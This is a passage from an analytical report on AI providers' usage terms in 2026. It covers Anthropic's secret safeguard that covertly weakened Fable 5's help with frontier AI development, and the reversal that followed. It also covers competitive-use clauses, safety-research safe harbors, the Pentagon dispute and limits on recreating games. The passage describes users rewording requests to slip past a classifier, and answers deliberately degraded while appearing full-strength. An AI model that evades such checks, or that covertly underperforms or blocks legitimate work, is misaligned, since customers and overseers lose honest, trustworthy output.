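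The secrecy could also have distorted research on the model. Understanding AI reports that critics feared academics would be unable to benchmark Fable 5 properly. A university group that tested how well Fable 5 could build training systems would have measured the safeguard along with the model, and might have published a reassuringly low score. At least one outside evaluator did not depend on Fable 5, because METR had tested an early version of Mythos 5 before the release, but researchers with ordinary accounts did not have that option.

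The secrecy also made sabotage, one of Anthropic's own concerns, harder to identify. The company expects that if Claude undermined another developer's research, people there would probably notice from its visible reasoning or inexplicable actions. But a hidden safeguard that deliberately weakens help with AI development would also produce inexplicably poor work, so a developer that noticed a pattern of failures couldn't have told whether the model was misbehaving or Anthropic was limiting it.

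The best argument for secrecy is that a visible block helps violators find a way around it. Suppose a rival asks Fable 5 to design part of a pretraining pipeline and sees the request go to Opus 4.8. The rival removes the word "pretraining" and tries again, then describes the project as a weather model. Each attempt shows whether the new wording works, and a script could make thousands of attempts. Mowshowitz quotes a user who reported, perhaps jokingly, that Fable 5 would help with research on how models work as long as he kept mentioning safety and never wrote "improve".

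A provider can resist this by blocking a much wider range of requests, including many innocent ones. If violators can't tell when they have triggered a safeguard, the provider can aim it more narrowly. Anthropic later gave this explanation, and Mowshowitz thinks it was the company's real reasoning. He says the hidden safeguard was the most user-friendly option that met Anthropic's requirements, judged only by the number of answers affected.

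Secrecy would have worked less well against frontier developers than this suggests. They can run the code that Fable 5 writes, measure how fast it trains a model and compare it with code from Opus or another company's model. They also knew from the system card that they should check. A graduate student with a small budget couldn't make those comparisons as easily, so the safeguard might have misled innocent users more reliably than the companies it was meant to stop.

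Mowshowitz's broader defence is that every AI company suppresses some outputs in ways users can't see, for example by training models to avoid sexual or violent material. But such training affects all users alike, and someone who asks for a violent story can usually see that the answer has been toned down. Fable 5's safeguard singled out customers by the work they were doing and gave them answers that looked like the best the model could produce.

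Mowshowitz sympathizes with the reasoning but concludes that Anthropic "really, really should have known" that the secrecy was unacceptable. The reason is partly practical, since a narrow hidden safeguard works only if everyone else trusts the company to keep it narrow, and Anthropic did not have that much trust.

The secrecy is the strongest point against Anthropic in this episode. Anthropic's safety reasons required it to limit Fable 5's help with frontier development, and the visible version that followed shows it could do so openly. The company has acknowledged that hiding the safeguard let it launch sooner, because a visible one takes longer to make robust. It could have delayed the launch or accepted more false alarms. This doesn't prove that its concern about safety was insincere. But even on the most charitable account, Anthropic was prepared to mislead paying customers for what it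 considered a good reason, which is worrying in a company that controls powerful systems.

### Disclosure in the system card

The public learned about the hidden safeguard because Anthropic described it on page 13 of the system card. The description covered the kinds of work affected, the possible methods, and the estimated shares of traffic (0.03%) and organisations affected. Because the share of traffic was so small, outsiders might have taken months to discover the safeguard, and Anthropic could have dismissed the first reports as ordinary errors. A company that wanted to deceive the public would have been much more likely to leave this description out.

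But Anthropic did not make the safeguard easy to find. In the passage of its launch announcement that Lambert quotes, the company covers the visible safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, and promises to inform users whenever one of them applies. A customer who read only that passage would have wrongly believed that Anthropic would inform users whenever any safeguard applied. Goldman writes that Anthropic seemed to be preparing for complaints before the release, but that it did not specifically address how people might react to the research restrictions. Mowshowitz also faults the company for burying the disclosure.

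A general disclosure also doesn't replace telling the person affected. Someone who had read page 13 would know that Anthropic weakened some answers, but not whether it had weakened theirs.

Anthropic still deserves some credit, because disclosing the safeguard in the system card made the criticism and the correction possible. Willison believed it was the first time the company had announced silent interventions of this kind. The disclosure was also an improvement on earlier in 2026, when, according to Goldman, developers complained that Anthropic had quietly rolled out changes to Claude Code that they thought made it worse. If companies conclude from the backlash that disclosing a hidden safeguard is riskier than having one, they may not disclose the next one.

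### The reversal

Criticism began within hours of the release, from both safety specialists who usually side with Anthropic and advocates of open models. Anthropic backed down late in the evening of Wednesday 10 June, according to Understanding AI. The company told reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a fuller statement from the company's developer account, which acknowledged that users should be able to see what safeguards are in place and why.

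From that week, Anthropic would visibly reroute flagged requests about frontier development to Opus 4.8, or refuse them through the API and give a reason. Customers could report mistakes in Claude's apps, and API customers could file an appeal. Anthropic warned that the change would cause more false positives, because a visible safeguard has to flag a wider range of requests to be hard to evade. Some innocent customers would therefore lose access to Fable 5 for requests that the hidden version would not have affected.

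On 11 June, Anthropic rewrote the relevant parts of the system card and listed the changes at the front. It replaced the original description, which included the estimate of 0.03%, with one that gives no figure. Customers affected by the restriction now see each fallback, but the public knows less about how many there are.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company said the restriction did not affect the vast majority of coding and machine learning work. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Lambert, in a note added to his essay, praised the quick change but warned that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

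The new safeguard is also milder than the contract. D.4 forbids customers from using any Claude model to build a competing one, yet when Anthropic's classifier detects a possible attempt, the app passes the request to Opus 4.8, which can answer it. Anthropic may have chosen this approach because it worries mainly about what its most capable model adds, which would fit the safety case. Or the classifier may be unable to distinguish a rival from a student with a similar question, so refusing outright would block too many legitimate users.

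Mowshowitz gives Anthropic an A+ for the speed of its reversal, because it did not first try to defend its mistake in public, and a B− for its explanation, because it did not take enough responsibility. The A+ is generous if it is meant to measure character, since the reversal is better evidence that Anthropic responds to pressure than that it would have corrected itself without any. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing at the start of the month, and any company in that position would want to end a damaging story quickly. Its reported retreat over non-disparagement clauses had also followed public criticism.

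It matters that Anthropic could correct the mistake within days, because a frontier developer will make other bad decisions, and one that admits them quickly is safer than one that defends them. But this mistake was easy to reverse and visible to Anthropic's critics, and neither may be true of a mistake in how the company uses a powerful model internally.

### The effect on trust

Anthropic had little time to show how the visible version worked. On 12 June, it suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with US export controls, then restored it on 1 July, according to a notice for Claude Opus 5 that Willison (2026) quotes.

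When Fable 5 returned, many users were convinced that Anthropic had made it less intelligent. According to *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), an outside benchmarking group found within a day that the model's parameters had not changed and that a classifier was sending the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. Anthropic had promised to show users every fallback, so either the notices were easy to miss or people no longer believed them. The users were wrong about the model, but a month earlier Anthropic had announced that it would do something very similar to what they suspected.

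The visible safeguards also reduce performance. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of practical programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In about a fifth of its attempts, Fable 5 triggered a safeguard and Opus 4.8 finished the task. Opus scored 82.7% by itself, so the fallback erased more than two-thirds of the newer model's advantage on this test. But customers can see a loss like this in a published table and decide whether Fable 5 is still worth the higher price, which they couldn't do with a hidden limit.

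Anthropic has since adjusted its visible biology safeguards, cutting the number of blocks by about 85% in August, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a fallback model, which is now Opus 5. Customers can push for this kind of correction only when they know that a safeguard has blocked them.

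### Later Claude models and other developers

It is less clear what became of the safeguard for frontier development. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, from 1 September, gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of areas covered by the model's additional safeguards. Unlike the June card, it has no section on novel safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), from 9 November, likewise says Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

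Anthropic may have dropped the restriction, or it may have stopped highlighting a safeguard that was no longer new. It doesn't appear to have announced that Fable will now help with frontier development, and its contract still forbids customers from using Claude to build a competing model. The company has already apologised for a lack of visibility, and it should state plainly whether the restriction still applies. A start-up planning to build its training systems with Fable 5.2 would want to know before it pays for access.

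OpenAI and Google also ban competitive use in their contracts, but neither appears to have announced a comparable limit on its models' help with AI development. Understanding AI judged in June that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model. But outsiders can compare only the safeguards that companies disclose or that users can detect, so Anthropic may not have been the only developer to secretly weaken its answers to AI researchers, even if it was the only one to publish its plan to do so.

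More developers may soon have reason to try this, because the NSA, CISA and the FBI have recommended subtly altering responses to suspected distillers. That method is close to the one Anthropic abandoned in June. The case for secrecy is stronger against distillation by fake accounts, because the people behind them have already deceived the provider. But an honest customer whom the provider flagged by mistake would be in the same position as Fable 5's first users.

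## Customers caught by the ban on competing

Most businesses that pay for an AI model have no plans to build a rival to it. A competitive-use clause can still restrict them, either because the provider starts selling what they sell or because they want to train a small model of their own. Many of these customers cannot tell from their contracts what they are allowed to do, but few have publicly reported a loss.

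### When the provider enters a customer's market

On 30 January 2026, Anthropic announced 11 open-source plugins for Claude Cowork, a mode in which Claude carries out office tasks. One plugin reviewed contracts, tracked compliance and sorted non-disclosure agreements. Goodman reports in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse* that Thomson Reuters lost about 15% of its market value and LegalZoom nearly 20%. The plugin was simple. According to LawNext's *Anthropic's Legal Plugin for Claude Cowork May Be the Opening Salvo* (2026), it was aimed at companies' own legal departments, and Anthropic advised having licensed attorneys review its work. But it was the first legal product that a developer of foundation models had built into its own platform.

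Investors worried about lost sales, but some legal-software companies also had a contractual problem. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) notes that these companies build their products on models such as Claude. They were now buying from a company that competed for their customers.

Suppose a start-up has sold contract-review software since 2024. The software sends clients' contracts to Claude and displays the clauses Claude flags, and the start-up's engineers also use Claude to write code. In 2024, section A.1 of Anthropic's commercial terms plainly allowed this, and Anthropic had no legal product. Since January 2026, the software has done much the same job as the plugin. If section D.4 covers anything that competes with Anthropic's current products, the start-up risks a breach each time it uses Claude to build a new version.

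Anthropic can therefore widen the ban faster by launching a product than by amending its terms. It normally has to give notice of new contract terms, but not of its entry into a customer's market. Past tolerance also gives customers little protection, because under section M.3 Anthropic doesn't give up a right by delaying its use. It could ignore the start-up for two years and then suspend it.

The start-up has a good counterargument. If D.4 banned every product that overlaps with one of Anthropic's, the permission in A.1 would shrink each time Anthropic launched a product, and by now it would exclude a good deal of business software. Courts and arbitrators usually prefer a reading that gives every term some effect. But A.1 begins with "Subject to these Terms", which suggests that D.4 prevails where the two conflict.

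The problem is smaller with OpenAI and Google because their clauses cover only competing models, but more models compete with theirs as they add products. OpenAI keeps the same version of its policies in force for a business customer until the customer renews or places a new order, but the products the customer may not compete with can change in the meantime.

xAI has recently gone the other way. Its enterprise terms of May 2026 barred customers from using its services to help develop anything "similar to or competitive with any Service". SpaceX issued new enterprise terms on 27 October that contain no such ban, although customers must also follow a separate acceptable-use policy. Evidently a frontier developer can sell access to its models without a general ban on competing products in its main contract.

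### How narrowly Anthropic reads its clause

Anthropic's public explanation of the clause is mostly about training. In its help article, Anthropic also says that customers may use outputs to "power features within your products" and to generate content for their own customers. Every prohibited use listed there concerns models, which implies that contract-review software is fine. But Anthropic doesn't say in the article, or apparently anywhere else, what happens when it sells similar software.

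Anthropic's conduct also suggests that it reads D.4 narrowly. It has promised more computing capacity to Cursor, which competes directly with Claude Code. In February 2026, within a month of releasing the legal plugin, Anthropic announced connections between Cowork and several outside products, including some from the legal companies Harvey and LegalZoom. There seems to be no public report of Anthropic using D.4 against a legal-software company.

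If Anthropic reads D.4 this narrowly, it could easily reword the clause to match, by limiting it to competing AI models or by judging whether a product competed when the customer first sold it. Either change would protect the start-up without letting anyone distil Claude.

The contract guards against Anthropic studying a customer's prompts to copy its product. Under section E, inputs and outputs are the customer's confidential information, and Anthropic may use them only to exercise its rights and perform its obligations under the contract. Anthropic still knows how much each customer spends, which is useful for choosing its next market.

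The start-up may face a bigger contractual risk than D.4. Anthropic can end its standard contract for any reason on 30 days' notice, so a company that builds its product on Claude would depend on Anthropic's goodwill even without D.4. SpaceX has the same right but must refund prepaid fees for the unused period. OpenAI's 2025 business agreement is safer for customers because OpenAI can end it early only for a few reasons, such as a serious breach that the customer fails to fix.

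### Three customers under four contracts

The table applies the business terms of four providers to three invented customers:

- A legal start-up sells the contract-review software described above. It trains no models.
- A hospital has a provider's model label old nursing notes for signs that a patient might fall. It trains a small classifier on the labels and uses it only on its own wards.
- A safety group trains a small model on a provider's outputs to recognise when an AI agent is doing something harmful. It publishes the model for anyone to use.

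| Provider | Legal start-up | Hospital | Safety group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Unclear: "a competing product or service" | Unclear: D.4 bars "competing AI models", but the usage policy requires permission for any training | Unclear, for the same reason as the hospital |
| OpenAI | Allowed: the ban covers only "artificial intelligence models" | Allowed: a classifier that is "not distributed" | Unclear: publication rules out the exception, so the answer depends on "compete" |
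| Google | Allowed: the ban covers only "models that compete" | Unclear: no use "in clinical practice" | Allowed, if a small monitor doesn't "compete with the Services" |
| SpaceX | Allowed: customers may connect the service to their "own products or services" | Forbidden: no training of "other artificial intelligence systems" | Forbidden, for the same reason as the hospital |

Anthropic's contract is unclear about all three. The help article's list of permitted tools is some reassurance for the hospital and the safety group, but only written permission would settle the matter.

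Google's ban on competition does not stop the hospital, because its classifier does not compete with Gemini. But a separate rule may be a problem, since it forbids using Google's services in clinical practice or in any way that requires a medical device regulator's approval. The hospital could argue that it used Gemini only to label old notes, and that only its own classifier is used on wards. A hospital that trained a classifier to sort invoices would not need that argument, because sorting invoices is not a clinical use.

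Even where the table entry is "allowed", the hospital has to meet other conditions. OpenAI requires a signed healthcare addendum before a customer sends it protected health information.

OpenAI treats the hospital better than the safety group because the hospital keeps its classifier to itself. This is hard to justify by OpenAI's stated concern about copying capabilities without safeguards. A small model that can only label an action as harmful or harmless has little dangerous ability to pass on, and publishing it would let other developers use it as a safeguard. Requiring customers to keep their classifiers private is sensible in one respect, because otherwise a rival could call a more general model a classifier and sell it, but an exemption for small, single-purpose safety tools would prevent that more precisely.

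SpaceX is now the least strict of the four about competing products but the strictest about training. Its training ban covers every kind of AI system, including a spam filter. Customers can get an exception in an order form, which helps a large hospital with a procurement department more than a small nonprofit that buys access online.

### Windsurf

The best-documented harm to a business customer was to Windsurf, which makes a coding tool that offers several companies' models. On 3 June 2025, its chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 family of models, with less than five days' notice. The press had been reporting that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf for about $3 billion.

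Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic cofounder, explained the decision two days later at a TechCrunch event. He said Anthropic was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners, and that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of breaking the ban on competing, although Windsurf's product already competed with Claude Code.

Windsurf had to find Claude capacity from other suppliers at short notice, and some of its users had to connect their own Anthropic accounts to keep using Claude. Anthropic's standard terms require 30 days' notice to end a contract, but this might not have helped Windsurf, because Anthropic had only reduced the supply. Large customers also often negotiate their own terms, so the standard ones may not have applied.

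OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Another start-up, Cognition, bought Windsurf instead and announced that the tool would have full access to the latest Claude models. Windsurf competed with Claude Code as much after the sale as before it, but OpenAI was no longer its prospective owner. The likely reason for the cutoff was therefore Anthropic's rivalry with OpenAI, along with the shortage of capacity. Anthropic did not need a competitive-use clause to act on either.

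### Coding tools and Claude subscriptions

Anthropic charges API customers for each request, while subscribers pay a flat monthly fee and can use Claude Code up to certain limits. OpenCode, an open-source alternative to Claude Code, let people log in with their Claude subscriptions and use it at the flat price.

On 9 January 2026, Anthropic began blocking tools that posed as Claude Code. AI Hackers' *Anthropic TOS Changes 2025* reports that this broke many unofficial tools. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, explained that the tools produced unusual traffic without the technical data Claude Code normally sends back. This made it hard to help users with questions about their limits. Some users had also lost their accounts after a tool set off Anthropic's abuse filters.

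Shihipar said Anthropic's terms prohibited the practice, but he was not referring to the ban on competition. The consumer terms separately forbid automated access to Claude except through an API key or with Anthropic's permission. That rule applies whether or not a tool competes with Anthropic's products.

The restrictions also affected OpenClaw, an open-source agent that carries out tasks on a user's computer with whichever model the user connects. The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users* (2026) says that Anthropic updated its consumer terms on 18 February and urged OpenClaw users to switch to API keys. The terms are still dated October 2025, so Anthropic probably changed its guidance on them rather than the terms themselves. In April, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their normal allowance in OpenClaw and similar tools. Boris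 Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said Anthropic had not designed subscriptions for the way people used these tools.

The cost argument is plausible. A subscriber who pays $200 a month and runs an agent day and night could make requests that would cost $1,000 through the API. Anthropic set the flat price assuming that most people would use much less, and a few thousand such subscribers could make the plan unprofitable.

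But the policy also helps Claude Code against its competitors. In the same example, a heavy user would pay $200 a month to use Claude Code, if its limits allowed that much use, and $1,000 to do the same work with OpenCode. OpenCode might lose that customer even if it were the better tool. Safety explains little of this price difference, because OpenCode users can send the same requests to the same model if they pay the API rate. Anthropic is concerned about missing technical data partly because it uses that data to detect abuse, but it could have asked other tools to supply the data.

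These users lost out because tools they relied on stopped working or became more expensive. As with Windsurf, Anthropic caused this loss through its control over supply and price.

### Builders of open models

Developers of open models have changed their plans because of competitive-use clauses. When Stanford researchers released Alpaca in March 2023, they allowed only non-commercial use and gave three reasons. The first was that they had trained it on outputs from an OpenAI model, and OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models. The others were the licence of Alpaca's base model and a lack of adequate safety measures, so Alpaca would have been non-commercial even without OpenAI's clause.

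The ban more clearly burdened the software company Databricks. Its first Dolly model used Alpaca's training data, and businesses asked whether they could use the model commercially. To avoid OpenAI's restriction, Databricks had more than 5,000 of its employees write about 15,000 prompts and answers by hand for Dolly 2.0, which it released in April 2023. Anyone could use the resulting dataset, but few academic groups could recruit 5,000 colleagues to create their own.

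Builders can now avoid the problem more easily by learning from an open-weight model. The Apache Software Foundation (2026), which oversees many open-source software projects, has reviewed the terms of dozens of AI tools and models. It lists several versions of DeepSeek's models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B under standard open-source licences that place no restriction on output. Builders can distil these models without asking permission. But open-weight models still trail the strongest proprietary ones, so builders who obey the contracts have to learn from weaker models than builders who ignore them.

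Some open-weight developers restrict their competitors too. According to the foundation's review, Meta's licence for Llama 4 limits how outputs can be used to improve other models. Alibaba publishes the parameters of its largest Qwen3.8 model, but a company that sells access to models or runs an AI coding assistant needs a separate licence once its revenue passes $50 million over 12 months. Moonshot has a similar threshold for businesses that sell access to Kimi K3.

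A revenue threshold is clearer than the clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's contracts, because a company can check a number instead of interpreting the word "compete". It also exempts small start-ups and nonprofits. It would be a poor safety measure, because a small laboratory can train a dangerous model before it earns anything. But it would give a developer's revenue most of the protection that D.4 does, while burdening ordinary customers much less.

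### Safety research and the safe harbor

Independent researchers need to test models in ways that resemble misuse and to train models on outputs, and providers' terms restrict both. The best-known proposal to protect these researchers deals mainly with testing. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked developers to promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts for testing models in good faith, provided the researchers follow rules for disclosing what they find.

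The proposal would have independent institutions, such as universities, vet researchers in advance to keep people who misuse models from posing as researchers. Failing that, it would at least give suspended researchers a fair appeal. Hundreds of people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

Midjourney, which makes an image generator, had already banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that the generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films. That case concerned copyright, not a ban on competition, but it shows that a company can close the account of someone who publishes an embarrassing result.

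The proposal has had limited success. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the law against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works. It reasoned that the main obstacles for researchers were account bans and contract terms, which an exemption would not remove. In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes for reporting security flaws, published a standard safe-harbor statement for AI research. The statement protects researchers only from companies that adopt it.

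The current contracts still put researchers who test models at risk. Google and OpenAI forbid customers from bypassing their safety measures, which is what a researcher does when testing whether a jailbreak works. In May 2026, xAI expressly banned benchmarking. SpaceX dropped that ban in its October terms but classed "performance information relating to the Services" as its confidential information. A university that bought access under those terms and published Grok's score on a safety test could therefore breach them, unless the information was already public.

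Even a complete safe harbor for testing would not help the safety group in the table, because it is training a model. The group needs something closer to the research-use addendum that Davidson and colleagues propose. A developer could start by permitting only models that classify or monitor, below a stated size, with the training data open to inspection. Such models would be of little use to a rival, so the developer would risk little by allowing them.

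Nobody appears to have counted the safety projects that researchers dropped or never started because of these clauses. The harm to safety research is therefore mostly a reasonable inference from the contracts, whereas Databricks' extra work and Southen's lost account are documented.

### The Apache review and ordinary customers

The Apache Software Foundation's review is also the most useful evidence on customers who write software with AI but don't want to train a model. The foundation needs to know whether contributors can safely add AI-written code to its projects, which anyone may use for any purpose, including competing with an AI company. For each tool, it checks whether the terms restrict the output in a way that conflicts with the Open Source Definition, the usual standard for open-source licences. The review is a draft from August 2026 and is not yet official guidance.

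The draft sorts tools into three main groups. It allows output from the first, and from the second if contributors meet a condition, such as labelling DeepSeek's output as AI-generated. It advises contributors to ask before using output from the third, Category X. Ordinary output from Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and the consumer versions of Grok falls into the first group, even though their developers restrict its use for competition or training.

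These restrictions don't count against a tool, because they bind the account holder, not people who later receive the code. Suppose a contributor adds a date-conversion function written by Claude to an Apache project, and a company then uses the project in a rival to Claude. The company never agreed to Anthropic's terms for that code, and the contributor wasn't trying to build a competitor.

The foundation puts Windsurf in Category X, partly because Windsurf's ban on competing products covers the output itself. Of the 15 entries in that category, Windsurf's is the only one for which the foundation mentions such a ban. Windsurf's users therefore face a broader restriction on the code they produce than Anthropic places on its own customers, a year after Windsurf lost its supply of Claude in a dispute between larger rivals.

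A contributor may breach the terms of a tool that the review has cleared, because the review doesn't cover whether an account holder may build a competing product. For example, a developer who used Claude to improve OpenCode might breach D.4 even if Apache could accept the resulting code. The review is also limited to public terms, and a company with a negotiated contract may have different rights.

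The review suggests that the ban on competing changes nothing for most people who use these tools to write ordinary software. Nearly all the customers publicly accused of breaching such a ban have been AI developers, which supports this, although small companies' cases seldom become public.

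## Acceptable-use limits that customers object to

Anthropic's most expensive dispute with a customer was about acceptable use, not competition. In February 2026, it refused to let the US Defense Department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government tried to cut it off from all federal business. That autumn, much smaller customers complained that Claude would not recreate video games or do ordinary reverse engineering. The military limits cost Anthropic sales, whereas section D.4 protects them.

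### The Defense Department's demand

Judge Rita Lin's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how the dispute began. Much of that account rests on sworn statements by Anthropic's staff that the government did not contest.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since November 2024 through Palantir, a data analysis company. From March 2025, the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a version called Claude Gov. An addendum to the usage policy exempted Claude Gov from some civilian restrictions but would still have prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department appeared to have no objection. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed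 a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025.

In autumn 2025, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's own AI platform. The department wanted permission for "all lawful uses" of every version of Claude. Anthropic agreed, except for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that a model conducting mass surveillance might retrieve far more information than anyone intended and so break civil liberties laws. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the company also opposes domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Anthropic could therefore drop the weapons limit once its models improve, but it would still have reason to object to surveillance.

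In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. On 24 February, he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. If the company refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without its usage limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because together they treated Claude as both too risky to use and essential.

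Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide that kind of access. He had already told the department that if it chose another supplier, he would respect the decision and help with the handover.

### The designation and the courts

The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. In letters dated 3 March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Judge Lin noted that the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

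On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, which pauses a measure while a case continues. She delayed its effect for seven days to give the government time to appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). She stressed that the department could stop using Claude and find another supplier. But she found the broader response probably unlawful, and thought the government had designed it to punish Anthropic for criticising it in the press. In August, she struck down one of the two designations and blocked both Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

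Anthropic had to challenge the other designation in a different court, the D.C. Circuit, which ruled against it by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. The 2018 law at issue covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that this requires no bad motive, because the law concerns a company's conduct and not its reasons. Anthropic pointed out that it had no remote kill switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever.

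Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deceptive, subversive acts such as sabotage, and wrote that it did not apply to "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Lin, who wrote in August that officials wanted to make "a public example out of Anthropic". The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department had excluded the company for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

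The D.C. Circuit left Lin's ruling in place, so the government may keep Claude out of military systems but may not enforce the wider bans. The department stopped using Claude in early October, though it had planned to finish by the end of August, according to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean report that cites the BBC. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, published on 20 November, expects the full court to agree because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

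### Why keeping a clause is stronger evidence than writing one

Anthropic seems to have lost nothing by writing its limits into the terms for Claude Gov. The department accepted them and later signed a large agreement. A company with no real commitment to the limits could have written the same terms to please its staff, then deleted them when a customer complained.

By refusing to delete them, Anthropic put the $200 million agreement at risk, and it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. It knew roughly what to expect, because Hegseth had spelled out his threat two days before Amodei refused.

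Suppose, again with invented figures, that 60% of trustworthy developers and 15% of untrustworthy ones would have refused under that threat. Refusal would then be four times as likely from a trustworthy developer, so an observer who started out 50% confident that Anthropic was trustworthy would end up 80% confident. If both kinds of developer were about equally likely to write the limits, seeing them written would leave the observer close to 50%.

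The ratio could reasonably be lower. Anthropic may have expected the courts to protect it, and refusing probably helped it keep employees and attract customers who care about safety. Anthropic had also agreed to lift every other restriction for the department, so its refusal is evidence of commitment to two limits, not to the whole usage policy. The refusal is even weaker evidence about whether the company would slow its own AI development, which is a different sacrifice.

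Even so, the refusal is much better evidence of good faith than anything Anthropic has done with its competitive-use clause, because the clause rarely puts the company's revenue at risk.

### Whether a company should limit an elected government

The department objected mainly that these decisions were not Anthropic's to make. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said a firm can't sell AI to the department and then refuse to "let it do Department of War things". Voters can remove a president and Congress can defund a programme, but nobody elected Amodei. If the military came to depend on Claude, a few executives could gain influence over operations they knew little about.

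According to the D.C. Circuit's opinion, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised concern that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei said publicly that the company had never objected to particular military operations.

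The objection is strong when a supplier might change or withdraw a model during an operation, but much weaker when the supplier announces before the sale what its product is not for. The department knew about Anthropic's limits for about a year and could have bought from someone else at any time. If the limits gave Anthropic a veto, it covered only what Anthropic's own product did. A contract can also address the worry about interruptions more narrowly, by forbidding the supplier to change a model without notice and by guaranteeing a transition period.

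"All lawful uses" also sounds more protective than it is, because the law may not yet address what AI can do. An agency might lawfully buy more location records than any human staff could read, then use a model to build a profile of every resident. Until legislators decide whether to allow that, a supplier's refusal may be one of the few obstacles.

Security Boulevard's *AI Governance by Terms of Service is Not Governance at All* argues that legislation should set such limits, because a company can amend, waive or selectively enforce its terms, and competition will push it to do so. This is a good argument for legislation, but it is a poor reason to tell Anthropic to give in before a law exists.

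### OpenAI and the other replacements

By June, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Hegseth had told Anthropic in February that none of the department's many other vendors had ever raised the same concerns.

If officials followed Hegseth's January memo, OpenAI's military contract permits any lawful use and is more permissive than what Anthropic offered. It is unclear from the memo whether OpenAI keeps other kinds of limits, such as refusals trained into its models. OpenAI's standard terms for government buyers also make an abrupt cutoff less likely, because a suspension has to go through the government's disputes procedure. They therefore address the department's worry about interruptions better than Anthropic's standard terms do.

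It would be unfair to infer much about OpenAI's character from this. Judge Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Many companies with sincere safety commitments would accept under that threat, so acceptance is weak evidence that a company lacks them.

### Games and reverse engineering

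Around 27 October 2026, Anthropic added two sentences to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's request. The sentences permit original games, games in a genre and games made from the user's own designs, but not "a recreation of a specific existing game, even if it is renamed". Parreno (2026) reports in *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations* that a user found and published the rule, and said there was no setting to turn it off.

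Addy Osmani of Anthropic confirmed the change on 30 October. In a post quoted in *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update* (Leong, 2026), he wrote that "using Claude to infringe IP is against our usage policy" and that the new sentences applied to Claude Opus 5.5.

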